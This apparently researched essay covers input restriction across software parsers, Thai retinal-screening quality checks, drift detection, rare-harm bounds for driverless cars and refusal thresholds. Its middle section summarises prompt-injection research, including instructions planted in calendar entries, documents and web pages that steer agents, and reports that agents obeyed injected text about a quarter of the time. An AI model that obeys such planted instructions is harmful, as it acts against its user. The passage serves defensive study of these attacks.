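Let L be the set of strings that the grammar generates. The admission rule is g(x) = 1 if x is in L, and 0 otherwise. A parser checks each input against the grammar. "REFUND 20481377 late" is in L, but "REFUND 20481377 late, please" is not, so the parser rejects that whole message instead of dropping the last word and accepting the rest.

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is a school of computer security that holds that all software should treat its inputs this way. LangSec's *The Tower of Babel* blames the insecurity of the internet on improvised input handling, and calls formal recognition of inputs "the only path to trustworthy software that takes untrusted inputs". A developer writes the input grammar before the program and keeps it as simple as possible. The program then finishes checking each input against the grammar before any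 other code acts on it. Improvised input handling tends to mix checking with processing, so a program may have acted on the first half of a message before it finds a fault in the second.

Simplicity matters because a more complex grammar needs a more powerful checker. A program with a fixed amount of memory can check the refund grammar in one pass. It can't check whether brackets match when they may nest to any depth, because it would have to remember how many are open. For the most expressive grammars, no program can decide for every input whether it is valid. A designer who allows a very expressive input format may therefore make a complete check impossible. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* argues that a system's security depends largely on which computations its inputs can set off.

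A check can also fail when two programs read the same input differently. *Applications of Language-Theoretic Security Towards System Security* surveys this fault, which it calls a "parser differential". For example, the check may read 03/04/2026 as 3 April while the application reads it as 4 March, so the check approves one date and the application acts on another. The usual remedy is to parse the input once and pass on the result (here, a day, a month and a year) instead of the original text.

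LangSec's claim to be the only path to trustworthy software is too strong if "trustworthy" includes doing the right thing with a valid input. A customer can send a valid request to refund an order that arrived on time. The grammar guarantees that the input is of a kind the developers planned for, but somebody still has to check whether what it says is true. Grammars also help little with ordinary language, because a grammar loose enough to accept everything a customer might reasonably write would accept nearly everything else.

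### Photograph quality in Thai eye clinics

A quality check on images refuses any picture that falls below a threshold for something like sharpness or brightness. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied such a threshold under ordinary working conditions. It was part of a Google system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. The researchers observed the system's use in eleven clinics in Thailand and interviewed the nurses. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the fieldwork took place in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, in partnership with the Ministry of Public Health.

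Under the existing procedure, a nurse assessed each photograph and then sent it to an ophthalmologist for review. Beede and colleagues found that the nurses' ability to judge the photographs varied. Software that gave a reliable answer on the spot would have been a clear improvement.

But the researchers found that clinics with limited resources could not always provide images of the quality the model required. A retinal camera takes its picture through the pupil, which shrinks in bright light, so a clinic that can't darken a room tends to take poor photographs. A dirty lens, a patient who moves or a cataract can also spoil the image. Taking another photograph helps if the patient blinked, but not if the room is too bright, because the light will spoil the next one too.

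Accuracy tests can miss this problem completely. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared an algorithm with human graders on 25,326 gradable retinal images from Thailand's national screening programme. The comparison therefore measured accuracy on images that had already passed a quality test, and did not measure coverage.

The harm done by refusing a photograph depends on who is available to examine the patient instead. Thailand has about 1,500 ophthalmologists, including 200 retinal specialists, for roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes. If a national programme photographed all of them once a year and its quality check refused the photographs of one patient in ten, 450,000 people would need another appointment, or 300 for every ophthalmologist. Each of them might lose a day's work and have to pay for the journey, and most would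 have nothing wrong with their eyes.

Refusal can also leave disease undetected. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 patients attend a screening and the check refuses 100. Of the 900 it admits, 90 have the disease, and the software detects 81 and misses 9. Among the 100 refused, 20 have it, because cataracts and other eye problems make photographs worse. If only half of the refused patients attend their next appointment, another 10 cases go undetected. The software's published sensitivity would be 90 per cent, but the programme would have found only 91 of 110 cases, or 83 per cent. A clinic should therefore count refused patients in its results and check what becomes of them.

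A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, did include patients with unusable photographs. It followed 7,651 eligible patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The software read the photographs and recommended referrals immediately, and regional retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The software's accuracy for vision-threatening retinopathy was 94.7 per cent. The programme referred 31.5 per cent of patients, for retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, ungradable images or poor eyesight. The share referred because of unusable photographs was probably far lower, since that total includes everyone with referable disease.

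*Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a published comment on the study, describes the study's findings on feasibility and the delivery of care as more valuable than its accuracy figures. The questions it lists as unresolved include whether an immediate result makes patients more likely to attend a referral and whether software judges ungradable images more objectively. In the example above, attendance matters as much as accuracy. If all the refused patients attended, the programme would find 101 of the 110 cases.

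An autonomous screening device, which gives its result without a specialist checking the image, needs a tighter restriction than the Thai programme used. A regulator can approve such a device for one camera model and one group of patients, for example adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of eye disease. Fixing the camera removes differences in lenses, colour and resolution, and fixing the patient group excludes people whose eyes differ from those in the trial. The room and the person taking the photograph can still vary, so the device also needs a quality check. A clinic with a different camera cannot use the device until it buys the approved one, which may be hardest for the clinics with the fewest specialists.

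### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser or an email account, that it can use without a person choosing each step. It often has to read web pages and messages from strangers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains that language models don't reliably separate their user's instructions from other text they read. In a prompt injection, someone exploits this basic weakness by placing instructions in text that the agent will process. The paper cites a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an agent using GPT-4 followed the injected instructions about a quarter of the time.

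Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The text still enters the system, but the design restricts how it can affect the agent's tools. Shutting out untrusted text altogether would make an email assistant useless, because it couldn't read email.

Let r be the user's request and u the untrusted text. An ordinary agent chooses its actions A as a function of both, A(r, u). An agent with a completely fixed plan uses only A(r). Most useful plans need something in between,

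A(r, b(u), v(u)),

where b(u) selects one of k branches written in advance and v(u) is a value of a declared type. If the type has m possible values, u can influence the actions by at most log₂ k + log₂ m bits. With four branches and one yes-or-no answer, that is 3 bits.

**A fixed plan.** *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. A trusted planner reads the user's request and lists the necessary tool calls before the agent reads anything untrusted. A monitor then allows or denies each call. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to a manager. The plan is to read the calendar and then write one email to the manager's address. A calendar entry written by a stranger can't add a second email or change the recipient, but it can still change the email's content, which comes from the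 calendar.

**Typed extraction.** To limit that remaining influence, a designer can use two models. One plans and has the tools but never reads untrusted text. The other, called the quarantined model, reads that text but has no tools and can return only a value of the declared type. If a user wants to send this month's invoices to the accounts department, the quarantined model can answer yes or no for each file. A file with deceptive text can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't affect how the system handles other files.

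Loose types weaken this protection. For a programming assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest converting outside documentation into a strict description with method names of at most 30 characters. A 30-character name made of letters, digits and underscores can hold about 179 bits, enough for a short phrase. They claim only that an injected instruction is unlikely to survive the conversion, which seems right.

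Types can also control where a value comes from. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) require an agent to write its actions as a program in Haskell, a language with strict types, and run the program only if the compiler accepts it. In their example, an agent compiles bibliographies and may use only entries from DBLP, a computer-science database. The function that fetches an entry from DBLP gives it a type that the agent cannot produce any other way, and the function that writes to the file accepts only that type. The compiler therefore enforces an allowlist with a single source before the program runs.

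**Site allowlists.** An agent that operates a computer through its screen is harder to restrict, because one mouse click may open a tab or confirm a payment. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, present COBRA, which checks the web requests that clicks produce instead of the clicks themselves. The planner receives a list of permitted sites before the agent sees any page, and nothing on a page can extend that list. COBRA also has its own version of the clinic's quality check. Each reading of the screen must have a declared type, such as a price or a date, and the model that does the reading must return a value in that form or report that the information isn't visible.

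The list of sites was too coarse. In one set of published tests, it blocked all 5 attempts to send the agent to another site but none of the 14 attempts to misuse the site the agent was already on. When the researchers gave COBRA a list of approved operations for each site, it blocked all 19 attempts and the agent still completed every legitimate task. Neither list could stop two further attempts, which depended on the meaning of text the agent was allowed to post. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes a similar point about sandboxes, which confine a program to approved channels. A sandbox that lets a program send email also lets it send harmful email unless something checks each message.

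Detailed lists take work to maintain, because a website can change its operations at any time. COBRA requires the user to approve a site's description again after any change. Few sites publish such descriptions, so Zingrillo and colleagues also built a program that drafts them by exploring a site. Without human correction, its drafts contained every necessary operation for 18 of 25 tasks.

### Tasks completed with and without the restrictions

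Researchers usually report the share of attacks that succeed and the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes. Both figures are necessary because an agent that does nothing would resist every attack. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) measures task completion both with and without an attack in progress.

*Design Patterns* assesses usefulness qualitatively. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that limiting a file-management assistant to a fixed set of commands would lose most of the benefit of a language model. For an email and calendar assistant, they expect a fixed plan to reduce usefulness only slightly in most cases, because the choice of actions should rarely depend on untrusted text.

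CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), is the most widely tested system with a fixed plan. A language model writes a short program from the user's request alone. An interpreter then tracks which values depend on which others and checks them against a policy at each tool call (*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, 2026). *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) says CaMeL combines high usefulness with almost no successful attacks on AgentDojo, the standard benchmark, but reports a very different result on its own benchmark.

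The table gives completion rates from three of the 2026 papers. The figures can be compared within a row but not between systems, because the tasks differ. Elba is Zhou and colleagues' Haskell system.

| System and test | Model | Without restrictions | With restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COBRA, 361 computer tasks, best of five attempts | Sonnet 5 | 51.0% | 38.8% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 42.1% | 25.5% |
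| Elba, 735 runs under simulated attack | Opus 4.7 | 71% | 48% |
| | Opus 4.8 | 76% | 42% |
| | GPT 5.4 | 76% | 46% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 67% | 40% |
| CaMeL, 60 open-ended tasks | GPT-4o | 53% | 0% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 0% |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 0% |

CaMeL got scores of zero because Li and colleagues wrote all 60 tasks so that the agent has to change its plan after reading something, such as a checkout page that requires it to log in first. A program written in advance can't make that change unless its author foresaw the requirement. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such a change, so a system can do well there without changing its first plan.

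The two benchmarks are close to opposite extremes, and most operators' work will fall between them. If a share q of tasks needs a new plan partway through, and a fixed plan completes a share c of the others, it completes about (1 − q)c overall. With c at 70 per cent, a fixed plan completes 66 per cent of tasks when q is 6 per cent, but 35 per cent when q is 50 per cent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' optimism about email assistants depends on q being small. However, one of their sample requests is to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants, which suggests that q may not be small. A fixed plan can include a search whose subject is not yet known, but it cannot allow for a sender's unexpected request to fill in a form.

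*Agent-Sentry* (2026) independently tested CaMeL on tasks from both benchmarks. CaMeL blocked 99.3 per cent of attacks and kept 31.0 per cent of the usefulness, nearly all of it on AgentDojo tasks. It again completed none of the open-ended tasks.

A less rigid plan recovers some of the loss. Li and colleagues also tested DRIFT, which starts with a plan but can approve changes to it. With DRIFT, the GPT-4o agent completed 30 per cent of the open-ended tasks, compared with 53 per cent without protection, and the rate of successful attacks fell from 37.8 to 0.8 per cent. Several of the benchmark's creators also created DRIFT, so another group should repeat the comparison. The results don't simply favour the creators' own work, since the agent completed only 10 per cent of the tasks with PIGuard, a filter that Li also helped to create.

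Some of the loss occurs because the model struggles to write the plan, and better planning could reduce it. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined CaMeL's failures with the model MiniMax-M2.7 and found that the model usually wrote the code to gather information but stopped before writing the code to carry out the user's request. In these runs, both the attack and the task failed. *MetaPermit* therefore sorts runs into three groups: the task succeeds and the attack fails, both fail, or the attack succeeds. An operator comparing products should ask for figures in this form, because a low attack success rate alone doesn't distinguish the first two groups.

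Planning is hardest when the agent works through a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that plans for AgentDojo averaged about 4 branches, while their plans for computer tasks averaged about 40, mostly to handle windows or banners that might appear. On a set of 109 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 working under such plans completed 28 per cent at the first attempt and 57 per cent when success in any of five attempts counted. The paper's summary gives the higher figure, which assumes that something can recognise the successful attempt and that the failed ones did no damage.

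The same caution applies to the paper's claim that fixed plans improve small models. UI-TARS, a small model that operates screens, completed 24.4 per cent of tasks alone and 29.0 per cent with plans from a stronger model. But the 29.0 per cent figure allows three attempts. Counted in the same way, UI-TARS with plans completed 22 per cent in a single attempt, slightly less than it did alone.

COBRA's results with the same model in both roles are a better guide to how much performance is lost. Sonnet 5 kept about three quarters of its performance and Kimi K2.5 about three fifths. The tasks had no approved lists of operations, so COBRA limited web traffic only by site. Zingrillo and colleagues attribute the lower completion mainly to the difficulty of planning without seeing the screen. With Sonnet 5, completion fell from 74 to 30 per cent on spreadsheet tasks but rose from 61 to 78 per cent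 in VS Code, a program for writing software. Each group contains fewer than 50 tasks, but the average loss of 12 percentage points clearly hides large differences between jobs.

Elba lets the agent read something before deciding what to do next, but lowers the agent's privileges to those of the least trusted source it has read. Zhou and colleagues report that Elba, with policies enforced, completed roughly twice as many of AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks as CaMeL. The models they tested resisted all 105 standard attacks even without a policy, so the researchers simulated the worst case by making part of the system follow any injected instruction. In that simulation, 16 to 42 per cent of injections succeeded without policies, depending on the model. Enforcing policies stopped all of them but reduced the share of tasks completed by 23 to 33 percentage points.

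Whether the loss of convenience is worthwhile depends on how far an operator trusts the model itself to resist attacks. Resisting 105 known attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones, and Li and colleagues suspect that recent models have seen the standard attacks in training. A guarantee that doesn't depend on the model seems worth a large loss of convenience for an agent that can make payments, but probably not for one that only summarises public web pages.

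*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that the trade-off between security and usefulness may not be permanent. In its runs of CaMeL with one model, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded when policy checks were off. With the checks on, every attack failed, but usefulness collapsed. It also reports that a newer system, Randori, was almost perfectly secure and as useful as an unprotected agent. That would be a considerable advance if other groups confirm it, particularly on open-ended tasks.

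### Influence that remains

When an agent's fixed plan has branches, an outsider can still influence which branch it takes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, acknowledges that untrusted data can still have this influence. On a benchmark that Zingrillo and colleagues built around the problem, attacks succeeded in 94.4 per cent of cases against an ordinary agent and 89.5 per cent against an earlier design with a fixed plan, so the plan alone gave almost no protection. COBRA blocked all the attacks by limiting which sites, operations and values each branch may use, and it kept 97 per cent of the earlier design's usefulness on the same benchmark. The perfect score is less surprising because the researchers designed the tests around COBRA's components.

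COBRA also can't check a value that never appears in a web request. If a shop's checkout request contains only product numbers, the agent has to read the total from the screen. It may confuse the shop's price with a figure in an advertisement, and a price field accepts either number.

The hardest cases arise when the user wants the agent to do what a document says. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In another case, a document supplies the details of a payment. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds that four independently built systems fail on mostly the same few cases, and interprets this as a limit of the whole approach. The user has given the document authority over the agent's actions, so no restriction on form can separate a genuine instruction in it from a false one.

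COBRA asks the user for any security-critical value that neither the request nor an authorised source provides. For an unfamiliar bill, the user has to check and type in the account number, which is much of the work they wanted the agent to do.

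## Testing whether the admitted inputs stay stable

A map boundary, a sender check or a menu determines which inputs can reach the system, but the mix of admitted inputs can still change. An operator who relies on tests made before launch has to keep checking that current inputs resemble the tested ones. The easiest check is to compare recent admitted inputs with the training data. The operator can then estimate how often something entirely new will arrive, put an upper limit on the rate of serious harm, and have the system reject cases where its confidence is low.

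### Total variation distance

Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. If inputs fall into kinds, with shares p₁, p₂, … in training and q₁, q₂, … in use, the distance is

TV = ½ (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …).

The total variation distance (TV) between the test inputs and the inputs in use is 0 when each kind of input makes up the same share of both, and 1 when the two have no kind of input in common. If the system's failure rate on each kind of input stays the same, its overall failure rate can't change by more than the TV. With a TV of 0.1, a system that failed on 1 per cent of its test inputs will then fail on at most 11 per cent of its inputs in use.

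Suppose a company trains a system on equal numbers of refund requests and delivery questions. In use, 10 per cent of messages are job applications, and the rest divide evenly between the other two types. The shares change from 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, a total variation distance of ½ (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.1) = 0.1. If a rule refuses job applications, the shares among admitted messages return to 0.5 and 0.5, and the distance falls to 0.

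But a rule can also increase the distance, if it excludes a kind of input whose share was stable.

| Kind of input | Training | In use | Training, without C | In use, without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | – |
| Distance | | 0.1 | | 0.2 |

Removing C doubles the distance because the same disagreement about A and B is now spread over half as many inputs, but it doesn't cause more failures. If the system fails on 10 per cent of A and never on B, the shift adds 10 failures per 1,000 messages received, with or without C. Those 10 failures are 1 per cent of the messages handled before the restriction and 2 per cent afterwards, so the old test results now predict the failure rate less accurately. After every change to the rule, an operator should recompute the distance using only the training inputs that the new rule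 would have admitted.

### Two-sample tests

An operator can only estimate the true shares from samples, and two samples from the same distribution almost always differ a little. A two-sample test calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if the distribution had not changed. If that probability is below a threshold, usually 5 per cent, the test raises an alarm.

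The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares old and new values of a single number, such as a car's speed. It uses the largest gap between their cumulative curves, which show the share of inputs at or below each value. The chi-squared test compares how many inputs fall into each category. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many variables together, using a measure of how similar each pair of inputs is. Another method is to train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If it does better than chance on inputs it wasn't trained on, the distributions differ.

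Testing each variable separately is convenient but can miss a change in how variables combine. Suppose half of the training drives took place in rain and half at night, with all four combinations equally common. After deployment, half of the drives take place on rainy nights and half on dry days. Rain and night are each as common as before, so the separate tests find no change, even though the total variation distance between the two joint distributions is 0.5.

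*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) measured how well such tests work on two standard sets of small images, altered with noise, rotation and other changes. The best method overall compared an image classifier's output probabilities instead of the images. The table gives the share of shifts this method detected at the 5 per cent threshold.

| Shift | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
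|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts together | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Only 10 per cent of inputs affected | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| All inputs affected | 64% | 84% | 86% |
| One class of image made rarer | 7% | 40% | 70% |

The last row matters most for a restricted system because an admission rule can't prevent that kind of shift, and a test on 100 inputs would almost always miss it. The exact percentages may not carry over to other data, since they are averages over only five random splits of artificially altered images.

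A real shift can also be harmless. In one experiment, Rabanser and colleagues divided photographs of objects by viewing angle. The test correctly detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. The test also detected a shift between the original training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. To find out whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest having someone label the inputs that look most unlike the training data, then checking the model's accuracy on those.

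*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) evaluates an automatic alternative for models that work on tables of data. Its detector raises an alarm only if the inputs have shifted and the model's confidence has also dropped. Requiring both reduces false alarms but may also suppress some true ones. The detector caught every harmful shift on three of the datasets, 89 per cent on a set of tissue images, and 37 per cent on PACS, a set of pictures in different artistic styles. It couldn't do better on PACS because one of the two tests caught only 37 per cent on its own. The method also depends on the model losing confidence when it goes wrong.

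### Repeated tests and false alarms

Running a test every day produces false alarms even if nothing changes. At a 5 per cent threshold, a daily test on one variable should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, with a 79 per cent chance of at least one. Testing 14 variables separately should produce about 21 false alarms over the same period. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, but this makes real shifts harder to detect.

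In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five detectors daily for 30 simulated days on census records. To measure false alarms, Singh drew each day's batch from the reference data, so any alarm was false. One detector, the population stability index (PSI), is common in credit scoring. It is the sum of (q − p) ln(q/p) over a set of bins. Singh used ten bins and set the alarm at 0.2. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, about 12 days with 150, and fewer than 2 with 200. With ten bins and 50 records, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 9/50 = 0.18, so false alarms were almost inevitable.

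The KS test did best overall, raising few false alarms and detecting strong shifts on up to 90 per cent of the days they occurred. MMD raised few alarms but missed nearly every shift, so an operator should test a detector on deliberately altered data before taking a lack of alarms as evidence that inputs are stable. Some of Singh's results are doubtful. The KS test averaged at most 0.4 false alarms in 30 days, well below the 1.5 expected from testing even one variable. Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the full results show identical counts with and without it.

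### Estimating the chance of a new kind of input

Comparing two samples reveals little about inputs that appear in neither. For those, an operator can use an estimate that *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces to the work of Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input is of a new type is

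(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

This works because an observation removed at random from the sample is of a type not found among the rest only if that type appeared exactly once. The share of observations whose type appeared once therefore indicates how often the next observation will be of a new type.

Suppose a help desk sorts 10,000 messages by subject, and 400 subjects come up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next message has a new subject is 400/10,000, or 4 per cent. If the desk admitted only messages about an existing order, 8,000 messages would remain, and 40 subjects would come up exactly once among them. The estimate for the next admitted message would fall to 40/8,000, or 0.5 per cent. The rule would exclude a fifth of the messages and, by this estimate, about nine tenths of the new subjects.

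The 0.5 per cent figure is only a rough guide. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at no more than 0.618/n. For 8,000 observations, that bound corresponds to a typical error of 0.9 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. The error is often much smaller, but *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that no method can guarantee a small relative error for every distribution.

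The result also depends on how finely the operator divides inputs into types. If every differently worded message is its own type, nearly all types appear only once and the estimate approaches 100 per cent. If "order problem" is a single type, almost no input counts as new. Two inputs should count as different types if they might make the system behave differently.

The estimate can also be wrong because inputs about a new event often arrive in bursts. If a storm prompts 300 people to write about the same unfamiliar problem in one afternoon, that subject appears 300 times and so doesn't count towards the estimate, even though it was new that morning. The operator can reduce this error by counting each subject once per event.

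In a related calculation, *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) gives the number of recordings a collection needs before it probably includes every kind of traffic situation above a chosen frequency. If one kind makes up 1 in 10,000 situations, about 30,000 independent recordings give a 95 per cent chance of including it. If there are 100 such kinds, the same chance of including all of them requires about 76,000 recordings.

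### Putting an upper limit on rare harms

Most new inputs do no harm, so an operator also needs a limit on the rate of serious harm itself. If each trial causes harm with probability p, the chance of n harmless trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper limit,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, and warns that a report of no harm is only as good as the methods used to look for harm.

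The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials, but each subgroup needs its own count. If a system handles 300,000 requests without harm, the upper limit on the harm rate is 1 in 100,000. For the 3,000 requests that arrived at night, the limit rises to 1 in 1,000. California requires 50,000 test miles before an application. If those miles were free of failures, they would show only that the failure rate was probably below one per 17,000 miles.

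In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock used the same calculation to work out how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. This is the minimum, because it assumes no deaths. To estimate a death rate of 1.09 to within 20 per cent, the cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles.

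Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles by September 2026. This is close to RAND's minimum, but the Arizona news report *Data* describes a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car from behind, fell into the road, and was killed by another car. RAND's benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so this one should count. With one death, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is well above the human rate.

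Comparing Waymo with the average American driver is also questionable. Kalra and Paddock's figures are for cars that can drive anywhere, and they note that a more restricted vehicle needs a different human benchmark. In *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, Jacobs reports on an independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles, which found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. But half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. Crashes at low speed are usually less severe, so a fair benchmark for deaths on such streets would probably be lower than the national average. Restricting a car to safer roads may therefore make it safer, but also make it harder to prove that it is safer than a person. If the death rate for human drivers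 on those roads were, say, 0.3 per 100 million miles, the car would have to drive a billion miles without a death to prove it.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, raises a more basic objection in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. He argues that after any software update or change in the surroundings, earlier miles may no longer count as evidence of safety. A company that drove 10 million miles a month and updated its software monthly could never show, from the current version alone, a death rate below 30 per 100 million miles. This standard is probably too strict, since most updates leave most of the software's behaviour unchanged. A reply in the same thread, also titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defends the calculation that holds everything constant as a best case. If a company's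 mileage wouldn't support its safety claim even under that assumption, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

### Many individually rare hazards

The 3/n rule puts an upper bound on the total rate of harm, but that total could come from a few hazards or many. In the NASA talk *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary worlds in which a car meets one unsafe surprise every million miles. The first four rows of the table are his example, and the last row applies the Good–Turing estimate to it.

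| | Few hazards | Many hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds seen in a billion test miles | Nearly all, about 10 times each | About 1 per cent |
| Miles between surprises after fixing all those seen | Very many | 1.01 million |
| Chance that the next surprise in testing is of a new kind | Close to 0 | About 99 per cent |

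In both worlds, the car has about 1,000 surprises during the test, so the failure rate doesn't distinguish them. Fixing every problem found in the test would prevent nearly all later surprises in the first world but almost none in the second. A company can tell which world it is closer to by checking how many of its incidents are of a kind it has seen before. If most are new, more testing and repair are unlikely to help much. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) makes the related economic point that finding enough unknown hazards to be confident may cost too much.

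Restricting the inputs can help where testing can't. If a tighter boundary excludes 90 per cent of the hazards in the second world, the car goes from one surprise per million miles to one per 10 million, even though nobody has identified the hazards. A fence around a warehouse can exclude unidentified hazards in this way. This is much harder on public roads, because many rare hazards are unusual combinations of ordinary things. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. No map boundary could exclude the second case without also excluding many ordinary streets.

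### Refusing uncertain cases

If a company can't find every hazard in advance, the system needs a way to recognise unfamiliar cases as they arise. Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) draws this conclusion for cars. For classifiers, the method is called selective classification, which *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) defines as a pair (f, g), where f(x) is the model's answer and g(x) determines whether to give it. When g(x) = 0, the system abstains and the case goes to a person. The function g is an admission rule like the others, except that it usually depends on the model's own confidence.

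The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best threshold for refusing in 1970. The system should refuse whenever the probability that its answer is wrong exceeds the cost of a refusal divided by the cost of a wrong answer. If a mistake costs 100 dollars and a referral to a person costs 5, the system should answer only when it is at least 95 per cent likely to be right. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) notes that putting a cost on every error may not be practical. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyses two alternatives, in which the operator sets either a maximum error rate or a minimum coverage (the share of inputs the system answers) and then optimises the other.

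An operator can see the options by plotting the error rate among answered cases against coverage. In an invented example, the system answers 1,000 requests in order of confidence.

| Coverage | Errors | Error rate among answers | Error rate in the group just added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 15 | 1.7% | 7% |
| 1.0 | 39 | 3.9% | 24% |

If a refusal is a twentieth as bad as an error, then under Chow's rule the operator should stop at a coverage of 0.8. At 0.9, the overall error rate is 1.7 per cent, well below the 5 per cent threshold, but the last 100 requests admitted have an error rate of 7 per cent, so it would be better to refuse them. An operator who looks only at the overall rate will therefore admit too many requests.

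A single error rate can also hide the errors that matter. If one patient in 100 has a disease, a program that calls everybody healthy is wrong only 1 per cent of the time at full coverage, but it misses every case. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) warns that accuracy often misleads when one class is rare, and recommends allowing for different kinds of loss. A clinic should plot missed cases separately.

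Refusal based on confidence can supplement an external boundary, but it is a poor substitute for one. Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities it uses are correct, and they are least reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident on such inputs. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves for Classification* (2023) reports that a fixed refusal threshold brought no significant improvement in early experiments on changing data.

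### Unmeasured variables

Failures can increase while every test on the inputs passes, if the change is in something that nobody records. Suppose a car's cameras can't distinguish a dry road from one with a thin film of oil, and the car fails in 10 per cent of situations on oily roads and 0.1 per cent on others. If the share of situations on oily roads rises from 1 to 5 per cent, the failure rate triples, from about 0.2 to 0.6 per cent, but the camera images look the same.

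The correct response to an input can also change while the distribution of inputs stays the same, which *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) calls concept drift. For example, if a shop shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30 and customers keep sending the same requests, a model trained on the old policy will approve many that it should now refuse.

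To detect either problem, the operator has to check outcomes as well as inputs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a monitor that raises an alarm when the model's estimated error rises too far above its pre-deployment level, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. A simple version is to have people check a random sample of the system's answers. If they check 300 answers a week, a rise in the error rate from 1 to 5 per cent would raise the expected number of weekly errors from 3 to 15, which should be easy to notice. A rise from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent would raise it from 0.6 to 1.8, which would take many weeks to establish.

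### Seasons and slow change

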